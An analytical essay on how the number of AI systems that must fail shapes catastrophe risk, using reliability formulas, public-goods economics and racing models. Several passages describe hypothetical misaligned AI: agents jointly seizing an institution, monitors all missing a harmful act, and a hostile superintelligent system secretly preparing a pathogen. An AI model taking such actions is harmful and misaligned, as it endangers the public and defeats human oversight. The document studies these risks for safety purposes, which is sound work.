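# Weakest-link, best-shot and threshold structures of AI catastrophe

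## How many systems must fail: three structures and why they matter

The danger that artificial intelligence poses to society depends partly on how likely each AI system is to fail and how many must fail before a catastrophe follows. For some catastrophes, one failure is enough. If a single model gives a terrorist group a workable design for a pandemic virus, the good behaviour of every other model doesn't prevent the harm. Other catastrophes require several systems to act together, as when a group of AI agents seizes control of an institution that none of them could seize alone. Others happen only if every system fails, as when a company sets several monitors to watch the same agent and all of them miss the same harmful act.

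The distinction helps determine whether adding an AI system, built by another company to a different design, raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. The new system could cause a disaster, but it may also help prevent one. Which effect is larger depends on the pattern of failures the catastrophe requires. Most of the tools for working this out predate modern AI and come from reliability engineering, economics, voting theory, the theory of coalitions and epidemiology.

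Here, a system is an AI model or agent whose failure counts separately, while instances of the same model are copies. A failure is whatever event matters in each case, such as a wrong answer, a missed warning or a harmful act. The number of systems is n, the probability that a given system fails is p, and the number of failures needed to cause the catastrophe is k.

### The structure function

Reliability engineers work out how likely a machine is to work from how likely its parts are to work. Their basic tool is the structure function, a rule that takes the state of every part and returns the state of the whole machine. Huseby and Dahl, in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a course text from the University of Oslo, write the state of each part, and of the machine, as 1 if it works and 0 if it has failed.

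For catastrophes, it is easier to reverse the coding, so that 1 means a system fails or the catastrophe happens. Three systems can fail or hold up in eight combinations, and the structure function marks each one as a catastrophe or not. It contains no probabilities. Someone might know that any one of three systems could cause a certain disaster but have almost no idea how likely each is to do so, or might know how likely each is to fail but not how many failures would cause the disaster.

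Huseby and Dahl's one condition on the rule is that repairing a part must never make the whole worse. This means an extra failure cannot avert a catastrophe. The condition is usually reasonable, but there could be exceptions. For example, two misaligned systems with opposed aims might get in each other's way.

The rule can treat parts differently. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, describes a five-part network that stops working if parts 1 and 2 both fail, but keeps working if parts 1 and 4 do. Structure functions that depend only on the number of failures simplify this by ignoring which parts fail. They are still a natural place to begin, because changing how many parts must fail is enough to produce very different risks.

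### Weakest-link, best-shot and threshold structures

In a weakest-link structure, one failure is enough to cause catastrophe. TU Delft's *System Reliability* uses the example of a chain, which breaks if any one link breaks.

In a best-shot structure, catastrophe happens only if every system fails. An example from the McGraw-Hill chapter is a car that either its front or its rear brakes can stop, so the driver is in trouble only if both sets fail.

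In a threshold structure, the catastrophe happens when at least k of the n systems fail. The same chapter gives the example of a large truck with eight tyres that can keep going on any four of them, once someone has rearranged the wheels. The truck stops when a fifth tyre fails, so n is 8 and k is 5. The weakest-link structure is the special case where k = 1, the best-shot structure is the case where k = n, and other values of k fall between them.

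Engineers call a weakest-link structure a series system and a best-shot structure a parallel system. They also use the term "k-out-of-n", but their k usually counts the parts that must work, so they would call the truck a four-out-of-eight system. In Rausand's lecture slides for *System Reliability Theory*, a one-out-of-n structure is a parallel system. A system of n parts that needs m of them to work fails once n − m + 1 parts have failed.

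The names weakest-link and best-shot come from economics. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used them for public goods whose level equals the smallest individual contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, and Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, treated reliability as such a good.

The economic names describe how people supply safety, and a reader who applies them to how systems cause harm will get them backwards. If any one AI system can cause a disaster, everyone is only as safe as the least safe system makes them, so safety is a weakest-link good. A reader thinking about harm could mistake this for a best-shot case, because a single system's success is enough to cause the disaster.

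### The risk when failures are independent

Suppose each system fails with the same probability p and failures are independent, meaning that knowing one system failed gives no information about whether the others did.

In the weakest-link structure, the world escapes only if all n systems hold up, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The risk of catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the best-shot structure all n must fail, and the risk is

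p^n.

For a threshold structure, take first the chance that exactly j systems fail. Any particular set of j systems fails, with the rest holding up, with probability p^j (1 − p)^(n − j). There are C(n, j) such sets, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Adding up the cases from k failures to n gives the risk:

the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j).

Statisticians call this sum the upper tail of the binomial distribution. With p = 0.05, so that each system has one chance in twenty of failing, the formulas give these risks:

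| Number of systems | One failure suffices | It takes two failures | It takes all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | impossible | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8.6% | about 10^-13 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 96.3% | about 10^-130 |

The systems in the bottom row are no better or worse than the system in the top row. Only their number and the structure function differ, and between them these carry the risk from near certainty to a figure so small that nobody should believe it. (The independence assumption would break long before 10^-130 meant anything.)

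If the systems differ in quality, the products use each system's own failure probability, and the names of the structures become easier to understand. Suppose nine systems each fail with probability 0.001 and a tenth fails with probability 0.2. In the weakest-link structure the risk is 20.7%, nearly all of it from the tenth system. However correlated the failures are, a weakest-link structure is at least as risky as its least safe system, and a best-shot structure is at most as risky as its safest.

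### Adding one more system

Independence is a strong assumption, and two of the most useful results do not require it. Suppose that n systems are running, with any probabilities of failure and any correlation among them, and let N be the number that fail. Now suppose that another system is added without changing how the others behave. The total number of failures is then N if the new system works and N + 1 if it fails.

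If a catastrophe happens whenever at least k systems fail, and k stays fixed, adding a system can never lower the risk. The new system cannot undo a failure among the old ones, so every situation that was a catastrophe before is still one. The risk rises by the probability that exactly k − 1 of the old systems fail and the new one also fails.

If adding a system also raises k by one, the addition can never raise the risk. For k + 1 systems in the enlarged group to fail, at least k of the old ones must fail, because the new system can add only one failure. So any combination of failures that causes a catastrophe in the enlarged group would also have caused one in the original group. The risk falls by the probability that exactly k of the old systems fail and the new one does not.

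If three independent systems each fail with probability p = 0.05 and a catastrophe requires at least two failures, the risk of catastrophe is 0.73%. Adding a fourth system of the same quality raises the risk to 1.40% if two failures are still enough, but lowers it to 0.05% if three are now required.

Whether adding a system can raise or lower the risk depends on whether it also raises k, the number of failures the catastrophe requires. If k rises, even a system that fails half the time cannot increase the risk. If k stays the same, even a nearly perfect system cannot reduce it, so an eleventh model with an excellent safety record does nothing about a disaster that any of the other ten could cause. The new system's quality and its correlation with the others determine only the size of the change.

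The same reasoning applies to structure functions that depend on which systems fail, not just how many. Adding a system cannot lower the risk if it leaves every existing route to catastrophe open, and cannot raise the risk if every existing route now also requires the new system to fail and no new route opens.

The condition that the others behave as before is easy to overlook and often fails in human organisations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might reduce security through errors that affect all the guards at once, shirking, and overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

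Shirking is the easiest to quantify. Suppose two independent guards each miss a thief 5% of the time, so a thief gets past both with probability 0.25%. Adding a third guard may lead them all to relax, and if each then misses more than 13.6% of thieves, the site is less secure than it was with two. In a larger force, a smaller increase in the miss rate cancels the benefit of another guard. When an eleventh guard joins ten, a rise in each guard's miss rate from 5% to about 6.6% is enough.

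An extra guard might also steal. If one corrupt insider is enough to get material out, hiring another guard raises k for an attack from outside but leaves it at one for theft from inside. An AI system that guards against other AI systems could likewise be both a safeguard and a threat.

It is less clear how large these effects are in practice. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force as it added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Matthew Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, argues that Sagan's arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and do not rule out a large benefit from more guards. Bunn seems right. Sagan's mechanisms are reasons to check whether the condition holds, and the two results stand when it does.

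### A fixed count or a fixed share

In the cases so far, k either stays the same or rises with every added system. In other cases, the catastrophe requires a certain share of the systems to fail, so k rises with only some of the additions. Under majority voting, for example, a wrong verdict requires wrong votes from more than half of the voters.

If failures are independent, the law of large numbers implies that the fraction of systems that fail approaches p as n grows. The risk therefore tends to zero if p is below s, the share that must fail, and to one if p is above s. Convergence is fast. When p is below s, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the risk is at most exp(−2n(s − p)²).

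Suppose the catastrophe happens when at least a tenth of the systems fail. With p = 0.05, the risk is 40.1% for ten systems, 2.8% for a hundred and less than one in a billion for a thousand. With p = 0.15, it is 80.3% for ten systems and 94.5% for a hundred. With many systems, a modest difference in their quality can therefore move the risk from near zero to near certainty if it moves p from below one tenth to above it.

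The risk does not change smoothly as systems are added, because k, the number of failures needed for a catastrophe, is a whole number. Suppose more than half of the systems must fail, again with p = 0.05. Going from three systems to four raises k from 2 to 3 and lowers the risk from 0.73% to 0.05%. Adding a fifth system leaves k at 3 and raises the risk to 0.12%, which is still lower than the risk with three systems.

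If k stays fixed and failures are independent, the chance of at least k failures approaches 100% as the number of systems grows, however large k is. At p = 0.05, the chance of at least ten failures is 2.8% among a hundred systems but nearly 100% among a thousand, where about fifty fail on average.

This makes it important to know whether a catastrophe requires ten systems to fail or a tenth of all systems. With a hundred systems running, the two conditions are the same, so they could not be distinguished from records of past failures at that size, even though they imply opposite forecasts for a world with a thousand systems. Distinguishing them requires understanding why the failures add up to a catastrophe.

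### Common causes

AI systems rarely fail independently, because they learn from overlapping text, their makers use similar methods, and the same trick may work on several of them. A shared flaw, input or influence that makes several systems fail together is called a common cause.

A simple mixture shows what this does. With probability g, all the systems share one draw: either every one of them fails, with probability p, or none does. With probability 1 − g they fail independently. Each system still fails with probability p overall, and the correlation between the failures of any two of them works out to exactly g. When the draw is shared, the number of failures is either zero or n, so the structure makes no difference and the risk is simply p. Hence

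risk = g × p + (1 − g) × (risk under independence).

For ten systems with p = 0.05 the results are as follows.

| Failures that the catastrophe takes | Independent (g = 0) | Half shared (g = 0.5) | Fully shared (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest-link) | 40.1% | 22.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 10 (best-shot) | about 10^-13 | 2.5% | 5% |

In this mixture, correlation pulls every row towards p, the 5% risk from a single system. It lowers the risk in the weakest-link structure, because failures that would have happened on separate occasions now happen together, and the extra failures do no further harm. It greatly raises the risk in the best-shot structure, where catastrophe requires all the systems to fail together. Here correlation lowers the risk when one or two failures are enough for catastrophe, and raises it when three or more are needed.

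Huseby and Dahl prove that the opposite effects at the two extremes hold for any parts that are "associated", not just for this mixture. Association is a broad form of positive dependence in which parts tend to work together and fail together. An engineer who wrongly assumes that such parts are independent will underestimate the reliability of a series system and overestimate that of a parallel one. For structures in between, they conclude that one cannot tell in advance which way the error goes.

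Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, proves that dependence can only move risk between the structures. The risks for k = 1 through k = n add up to the expected number of failures, n × p, whatever the correlation, because an outcome with three failures, for example, counts once each towards "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three". In the table above, the full set of ten rows adds up to 0.5 in every column. Changing the correlation alone therefore cannot make a group of systems safer against every kind of catastrophe at once.

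Diversity among AI systems is commonly seen as a protection, but its effect depends on how many systems must fail to cause a catastrophe. If all of them must fail, diversity lowers the risk, because systems with different flaws are less likely to fail together. If one failure is enough, and each system is as likely to fail as before, diversity raises the risk, because the systems are more likely to fail on separate occasions.

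Data from real models show that correlated errors can lower weakest-link risk and raise best-shot risk. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Each model erred on between 28% and 36% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, multiplying the individual rates shows that all nine would have been right on about 29 questions and all nine wrong on about 0.04. The actual counts were 290 and 51. If a wrong answer counts as a failure, correlation cut the weakest-link risk (at least one model fails) from 97% to 71% and raised the best-shot risk (all nine fail) from 0.004% to 5.1%.

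Kohli's figures also test the mixture. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With g set to that value, the mixture predicts that all nine models are right on 28% of questions, close to the actual 29%, but that all nine are wrong on nearly 13%, about two and a half times the actual rate. It overestimates shared failure because it allows only for causes of error that affect all nine models, when some affect only three or five. Torrado points out that, more generally, the reliability of a group can change even when the dependence within every pair stays the same. Pairwise correlations, which researchers measure most often, therefore do not determine the probability that everything fails.

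A value of g around one half is plausible for at least some tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated rough magnitudes, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that level, thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, which suggests that in a best-shot structure, copies of a model increase n but add little to the effective number of independent systems.

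Ignoring a small correlation between errors can ruin a safety calculation. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a vendor of AI agents, propose running a task on several cheap models and taking the majority answer. If each model errs independently with probability p = 0.05, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time with five models. With thirteen, it is wrong about once in a million times, which meets their target of 3.4 errors per million. They then allow for correlation with the same mixture as above and conclude that eleven models would still meet the target with a correlation of up to about 0.99.

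That conclusion depends on an algebra error. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models of different families. At that value, the shared draws alone contribute 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, which is 4,000 errors per million, and adding models does not reduce this. Under their formula, thirteen models would meet the target only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

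## The dike and the city wall: who pays for safety under each structure

The calculations so far treated p, the probability that a system fails, as given. But p depends partly on how much developers spend on safety, and each developer's spending may depend on what it expects the others to do. If other companies' safeguards will probably stop a disaster anyway, a developer has less reason to pay for its own. Economists have studied such problems since the 1980s, beginning with a story about a flood.

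### The island of Anarchia

In his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen decides how high a dike to build along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone. If one citizen builds to one metre and all the others build to three, the island has one metre of protection.

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer compared this rule with the weakest-link rule, where only the smallest contribution counts, and the best-shot rule, where only the largest counts because one person's success is enough for everybody. Varian illustrates all three rules with a city under attack. A single wall's strength might depend on its builders' total work or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one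 matters.

The usual worry about public goods is free-riding, where people leave the work to others and too little gets done. Hirshleifer argued that this problem is worse under the best-shot rule but much milder under the weakest-link rule, because a citizen who skimps on the dike floods their own house too. He thought this helped to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their part.

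In 1985 Hirshleifer published a correction to one of the paper's diagrams, in which the two citizens' preferences had the wrong shape. In the corrected version, each citizen matches the neighbour's height up to a maximum, and won't pay for more however high the neighbour builds. The dike therefore ends up at the lower of the two maxima, while the efficient height lies between them. The correction left the main argument intact, but it shows that the citizen who cares least about flooding, or finds building most expensive, limits the whole island's protection.

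Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, pointed out that the dike story overlooks the possibility that a citizen could build a dike around their own plot. On a square island split down the middle between two owners, this dike would be three side-lengths long instead of two. It costs more, but the owner no longer depends on the neighbour. So whether a danger has a weakest-link structure depends partly on whether people can buy protection separately. For example, a bank can keep a faulty AI agent off its own network, but it would find it much harder to isolate itself from a pandemic.

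### Varian's model of effort

Varian turned these rules into a model of system reliability, with computer security in mind. Two people each choose an effort x_i. A unit of effort costs person i an amount c_i, and the person gains v_i if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. More effort always helps, but by less and less. Each person tries to maximise

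P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i.

The social optimum maximises the same thing for both people together, P(F) × (v_1 + v_2) − c_1 × x_1 − c_2 × x_2.

Varian leaves P general, but a specific formula makes the results easier to see. Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that each unit of effort cuts the probability of failure by the same proportion. Someone working alone then adds effort until the probability of failure falls to c/v. Suppose effort costs Ann and Bob 1 per unit, and Ann values a working system at 100 and Bob at 20. Ann alone would stop at a 1% chance of failure, and Bob alone at 5%.

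| Rule | Who works | Failure in equilibrium | Failure at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Ann | 1% | 0.8% |
| Weakest link | both, equally | 5% at best | 1.7% |
| Best shot | Ann or Bob | 1% or 5% | 0.8% |

Here an equilibrium is a pair of efforts that neither person would want to change alone. Under total effort, Ann does all the work. If Bob worked until the risk was 5%, Ann would still want to bring it down to 1%, so Bob can leave the work to her. Varian shows that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, unless the ratios are equal. Ann does less than is optimal because she ignores Bob's benefit. She can also be the wrong person to do the work, since someone who cares less might be able to do it at a lower cost.

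Under the weakest-link rule, Bob's effort sets the limit. Ann would willingly do more, but her extra effort achieves nothing unless he matches it. The gap between equilibrium and optimum is wider here than under total effort, which seems to contradict Hirshleifer. It is wider because Ann and Bob value the system so differently. If both valued it at 100, the weakest-link equilibrium and optimum would both be 1%, while under total effort the equilibrium would still be 1% and the optimum 0.5%.

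*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that a best-shot game can have several equilibria, each with a different person doing all the work. Ann and Bob's game has more than one, so Varian isn't quite right to treat best shot as equivalent to total effort, with Ann doing everything. Suppose Bob has already built a wall with a 5% chance of failure. Under total effort, Ann could build on top of it, spending 1.6 to gain 4. Under best shot, she would have to build her own wall from the ground up, spending 4.6 for the same gain. So she leaves the risk at 5%, five times what she would have chosen for herself.

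Cornes and Hartley also show that a person can gain by giving money to someone else, who then provides the public good. In their example, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's payoff is their private spending multiplied by the level of the public good. If one of them pays for the whole public good, that person spends 4 on it and gets a payoff of 16, while the free-rider gets 32. If the prospective payer instead gives 4 to the other person, the recipient spends 6 on the public good, and the payoffs rise to 24 for the giver and 36 for the recipient.

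Under the total-effort rule, if people are identical, their total effort in equilibrium stays the same as the group grows, but the optimal amount rises because more people benefit. Ten people like Bob would leave the risk at 5%, while the optimum for the group is 0.5%. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium for identical people matches the optimum at any group size. If costs differ, reliability depends on the person with the lowest cost under the total-effort rule and on the person with the highest cost under the weakest-link rule. Adding people at random therefore tends to make a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

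The structures also call for different laws. Under total effort, Varian finds that it is enough to fine the person who can prevent failure most cheaply, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. Under weakest link, everyone needs to take care, and making people compensate one another works badly because someone who expects full compensation has no reason to do so. Varian recommends a negligence rule for this case, under which people pay only if they fall short of a set standard. The standard also lets everyone know how much effort to expect from the others.

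### Between the extremes

Few real cases depend only on the smallest or largest contribution. If most of a dike is high and one stretch is low, a small flood might swamp only part of the island. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) counts dike building among the intermediate cases, called weaker-link and better-shot goods. Hirshleifer described the weaker-link cases as weighted sums that give the smallest contribution the most weight.

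Cornes and Hartley use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that one parameter controls how easily one person's contribution can replace another's. With equal weights it is

G = (g_1^ρ + g_2^ρ + … + g_n^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the g's are contributions and G is the level of the public good. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary sum. Lower values of ρ give weaker-link goods, and as ρ goes to minus infinity the formula approaches the minimum. Values above 1 give better-shot goods, and as ρ goes to infinity it approaches the maximum. Take contributions of 1 and 4 with ρ = −1, which gives G = 0.8. Adding one unit to the smaller contribution raises G by 0.53, while adding it to the larger raises G by only 0.03.

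Under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, a weaker-link game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the pure weakest-link game has infinitely many. In the simplest version of the weakest-link game, which Brooks takes from a textbook, two people can each pay 1, and each receives 2 if both pay and nothing otherwise. If both pay, neither wants to stop, and if neither pays, neither wants to start, because paying alone loses 1. When dikes can be any height, every matching height up to the lower of the two maxima is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by building higher or lower than the neighbour.

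Hirshleifer and Varian both expected people to settle on the best of these equilibria. Cornes and Hartley doubt it. They note that experiments haven't supported the idea, and that as ρ falls and a weaker-link game turns into a weakest-link one, its single equilibrium does not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium. If people care equally about private spending and the public good, everyone contributes half their income in the best equilibrium. In the limit of the weaker-link equilibria, each member of a group of n people contributes only 1/(n + 1) of their income, which is a third for two people and an eleventh for ten. Varian's result that a larger group of identical people does no worse therefore depends on their trusting one another to contribute as much as the best equilibrium requires.

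Uncertainty makes this harder. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which people know only their own costs, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Uncertainty may also be a problem when a group must reach a certain total to avoid disaster. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reviews literature finding that a known threshold can help people coordinate, but that uncertainty about where it lies greatly reduces their chances of success.

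### What people did in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the sum, weakest-link and best-shot rules with real players, who moved in sequence in some games and made simultaneous sealed bids in others.

*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on economic theory and experiments, gives the payoffs for the sequential best-shot game. The first player chose a contribution, the second saw it and chose their own, and the larger contribution determined the benefit both received.

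| Largest contribution | Benefit to each player | Net gain to a sole contributor |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

A selfish player who expects nothing from the other does best by contributing $3.28. A selfish first player who understands this contributes nothing, waits for the second to pay $3.28, and collects $3.70, while the second nets $0.42. This is more or less what happened. Together the players gained only $4.12, when a contribution of $6.50 would have gained them $6.70.

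Harrison and Hirshleifer report strong support for the theory under all three rules when players move in sequence, with the least free-riding in the weakest-link game and the most in the best-shot game. With sealed bids, players made only partial progress towards the predicted outcomes. This makes sense for the weakest-link game in particular, because a second player who sees a high first contribution knows it is safe to match it, whereas a player making a sealed bid has to guess what the other will contribute.

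In *Considerations of fairness and strategy* (1992), Prasnikar and Roth found that information matters in the best-shot game too. Harrison and Hirshleifer had not told players their opponents' payoffs, but had let them take turns going first, so they could work those payoffs out. Prasnikar and Roth kept each player in the same role for ten rounds. When players knew that both faced the same payoffs, no first player contributed anything in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player still usually paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but more than half the time the first player paid.

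People don't always tolerate free-riders. Varian's model implies that total effort can fall when players move in sequence, because the first player can commit to doing nothing. Gächter (2009) tested a two-person game with similar payoffs and found lower contributions under sequential play in one version. But first players gained less from going first than the theory predicted, because second players were willing to punish those who contributed nothing, even when doing so left them worse off.

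### AI developers as dike builders

Several authors have described AI safety as a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that companies and countries may underinvest because they can benefit from others' safety work without paying for it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes a similar point about preparing for emergencies, which benefits many but imposes costs on those who must slow down or keep spare capacity ready.

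These arguments don't distinguish between the three rules, but free-riding is mainly a problem under two of them. A shared discovery about how to detect deception in AI models is close to a best-shot good. One lab's success can serve everyone, so each lab may wait for another to pay for the research. Preventing models from helping to build a pandemic virus is closer to a weakest-link good. A lab can't rely on its rivals' caution, since its own model could still cause the disaster.

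A separate problem affects every rule. In Varian's model, only the people who choose the effort benefit from it, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no say in any lab's budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to prevent them. If the developer in the example above would lose 20 from a disaster and everyone else would lose 1,980, the optimal risk is 0.05%, but the developer would stop at 5% even if it were the only one in the world.

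The number of developers also matters, but accounting for it requires an extension that is not in Varian's paper. His minimum rule suits a single flood that tests every stretch of dike, and his maximum rule suits a single army that meets every wall. AI safeguards might instead fail independently. Suppose developer i's system fails with probability p_i = e^(−x_i), where x_i is the developer's effort. If catastrophe requires every system to fail, its probability is the product of the p_i, which equals e^(−Σx_i). A best-shot structure with independent failures therefore follows Varian's total-effort rule.

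The table shows what this implies for identical developers who each value safety at 20 and pay 1 per unit of effort, assuming they share the work equally and reach the best available equilibrium.

| Developers | Each system's p if all must fail | Risk of catastrophe | Each system's p if one failure suffices | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 37% | 5% | 5.6% | 16% |
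| 7 | 65% | 5% | 8.5% | 46% |
| 8 | 69% | 5% | no effort | certain |

If a catastrophe happens only when every developer's safeguards fail, each developer takes less care as others join. This free-riding cancels the entire benefit of the extra safeguards, and the overall risk stays at 5%. If each developer's chance of failure had stayed at 5%, seven independent safeguards would have cut the overall risk to less than one in a billion.

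If one failure is enough to cause disaster, developers also do less as the group grows, but out of discouragement. Each extra rival makes it more likely that disaster will happen whatever one developer does, so careful work achieves less. With eight developers, the only equilibrium is for nobody to try. This result depends on the formula's assumption that zero effort means certain failure, and real developers have other reasons to make their products safe. More generally, expecting others to be careful makes a developer less careful when disaster requires everyone to fail, and more careful when one failure is enough.

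Unlike dike builders, AI labs have a competitive incentive to skimp on safety, because a lab that spends less on it may reach the market first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and only the winner's level determines whether disaster follows. The race is worse than an ordinary weakest link because cutting safety raises a firm's chance of winning, which pushes its rivals to cut theirs. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster. At maximum enmity, the two seem equally bad, so a firm gets no benefit from a rival's safety.

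More competitors may make this worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. But racing isn't inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern for two firms in which the firm behind always races, but the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research and waits until either that research or its rival catches up.

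There is much less evidence than theory about what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that damage to a company's reputation could give it stronger reasons for care than short-term competition suggests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that incentives depend on where a firm sits in the supply chain. Companies that build competing products on top of a language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it doesn't capture the full value of making it safer.

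The closest thing to a behavioural test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A few strategies that respond to the rival's behaviour could reproduce these patterns. The game was simple and its players were not AI companies, but the result suggests that in a race, a developer who sees a rival neglect safety is more likely to copy it than to compensate with extra care.

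## An engineered pandemic: when one system is enough

A developer that neglects safety does the most damage where nobody else's care can make up for it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, a future with several AI systems far more capable than people, some friendly and at least one hostile. It argues that the friendly ones might not be able to protect anyone, because the hostile one could choose an attack that is hard to stop even with their help, such as a lethal, contagious pathogen prepared in secret.

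Because of the secrecy, the defenders can't begin until the pathogen is spreading. People then have to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, which Bengio and colleagues expect to take months or years. In the meantime the attacker could release something else. The defenders' task is also much larger, since they need to protect most of the world's population while the attacker needs only one release.

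Superhuman AI on the defenders' side would speed up only part of the work of developing and producing a vaccine. The slow steps may be clinical trials and industrial production, not finding a candidate. If finding one takes a month and everything else takes eleven, AI systems that found it instantly would shorten the wait from twelve months to eleven.

The argument assumes that one system could make all the preparations unnoticed and that the world would have no defence ready. Either assumption could be false, because friendly systems might spot the preparations or help build vaccine factories years ahead. How well other AIs could contain a rogue one is a large question in itself. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how likely the scenario is, but they call for much more work on detecting rogue systems and preparing countermeasures.

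### How safe each system would have to be

If the assumptions hold, the catastrophe has a weakest-link structure. A failure here means that a system carries out such an attack, or gives someone else the means to, within a year. To keep the total risk at R with n independent systems, each may fail with probability

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n),

which is very close to R/n when R is small. For a total risk of 1%, each of 10 systems may fail with a probability of about 0.1%, and each of 1,000 with about 0.001%. A budget of R/n is enough even if failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one system fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.

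Bengio and colleagues cite the accepted standard in aviation, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An AI system that met this standard and ran all year would have about a 0.0009% chance of failing catastrophically, close to the risk budget for each system when there are a thousand. They add that nobody can yet measure AI risks with anything like that precision.

It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1%, because at a 1% risk the world would still have a 5% chance of getting through that period safely. This is true whether there are ten systems or a thousand. Developers therefore have to rely on tests, near misses and an understanding of how failures arise. Tests can fit many trials into a short time, but they help only if the system behaves in a test as it would outside.

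### Copies and independently trained models

Companies run many copies of each model, so it isn't obvious what n should be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has left a model with a dangerous flaw, and that each copy of a flawed model has a one in a thousand chance of acting on it in a given year. Each copy then has a 0.001% chance of failing that year. The table compares copies of this model with independent systems that are each just as likely to fail.

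| Number running | Risk from copies of one model | Risk from independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |

The risk can't exceed the 1% chance that the flaw exists, however many copies of the model run, because either all of them have the flaw or none do. With ten independently trained models, each with its own 1% chance of a flaw and ten thousand copies running, the risk is 9.6%.

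Many copies of a system count as few independent draws only when the cause of failure is something they share. If failure depends on who is using a copy, for example because a terrorist finds a way around its safeguards, then more copies used by more people mean more chances of failure.

Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between. In Kohli's test of nine language models, the chance that at least one answered wrongly was about the same as for three independent models. Wrong answers to reading questions are a poor guide to catastrophic acts, but the result suggests that counting companies would overstate the number of independent draws. Counting successive versions of one model might also overstate it, because Bengio and colleagues point out that a system and its improved successors may share the same goals.

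### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

A single actor can cause a disaster without being hostile or careless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic country's judgement.

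They also give a real example, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them, but in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

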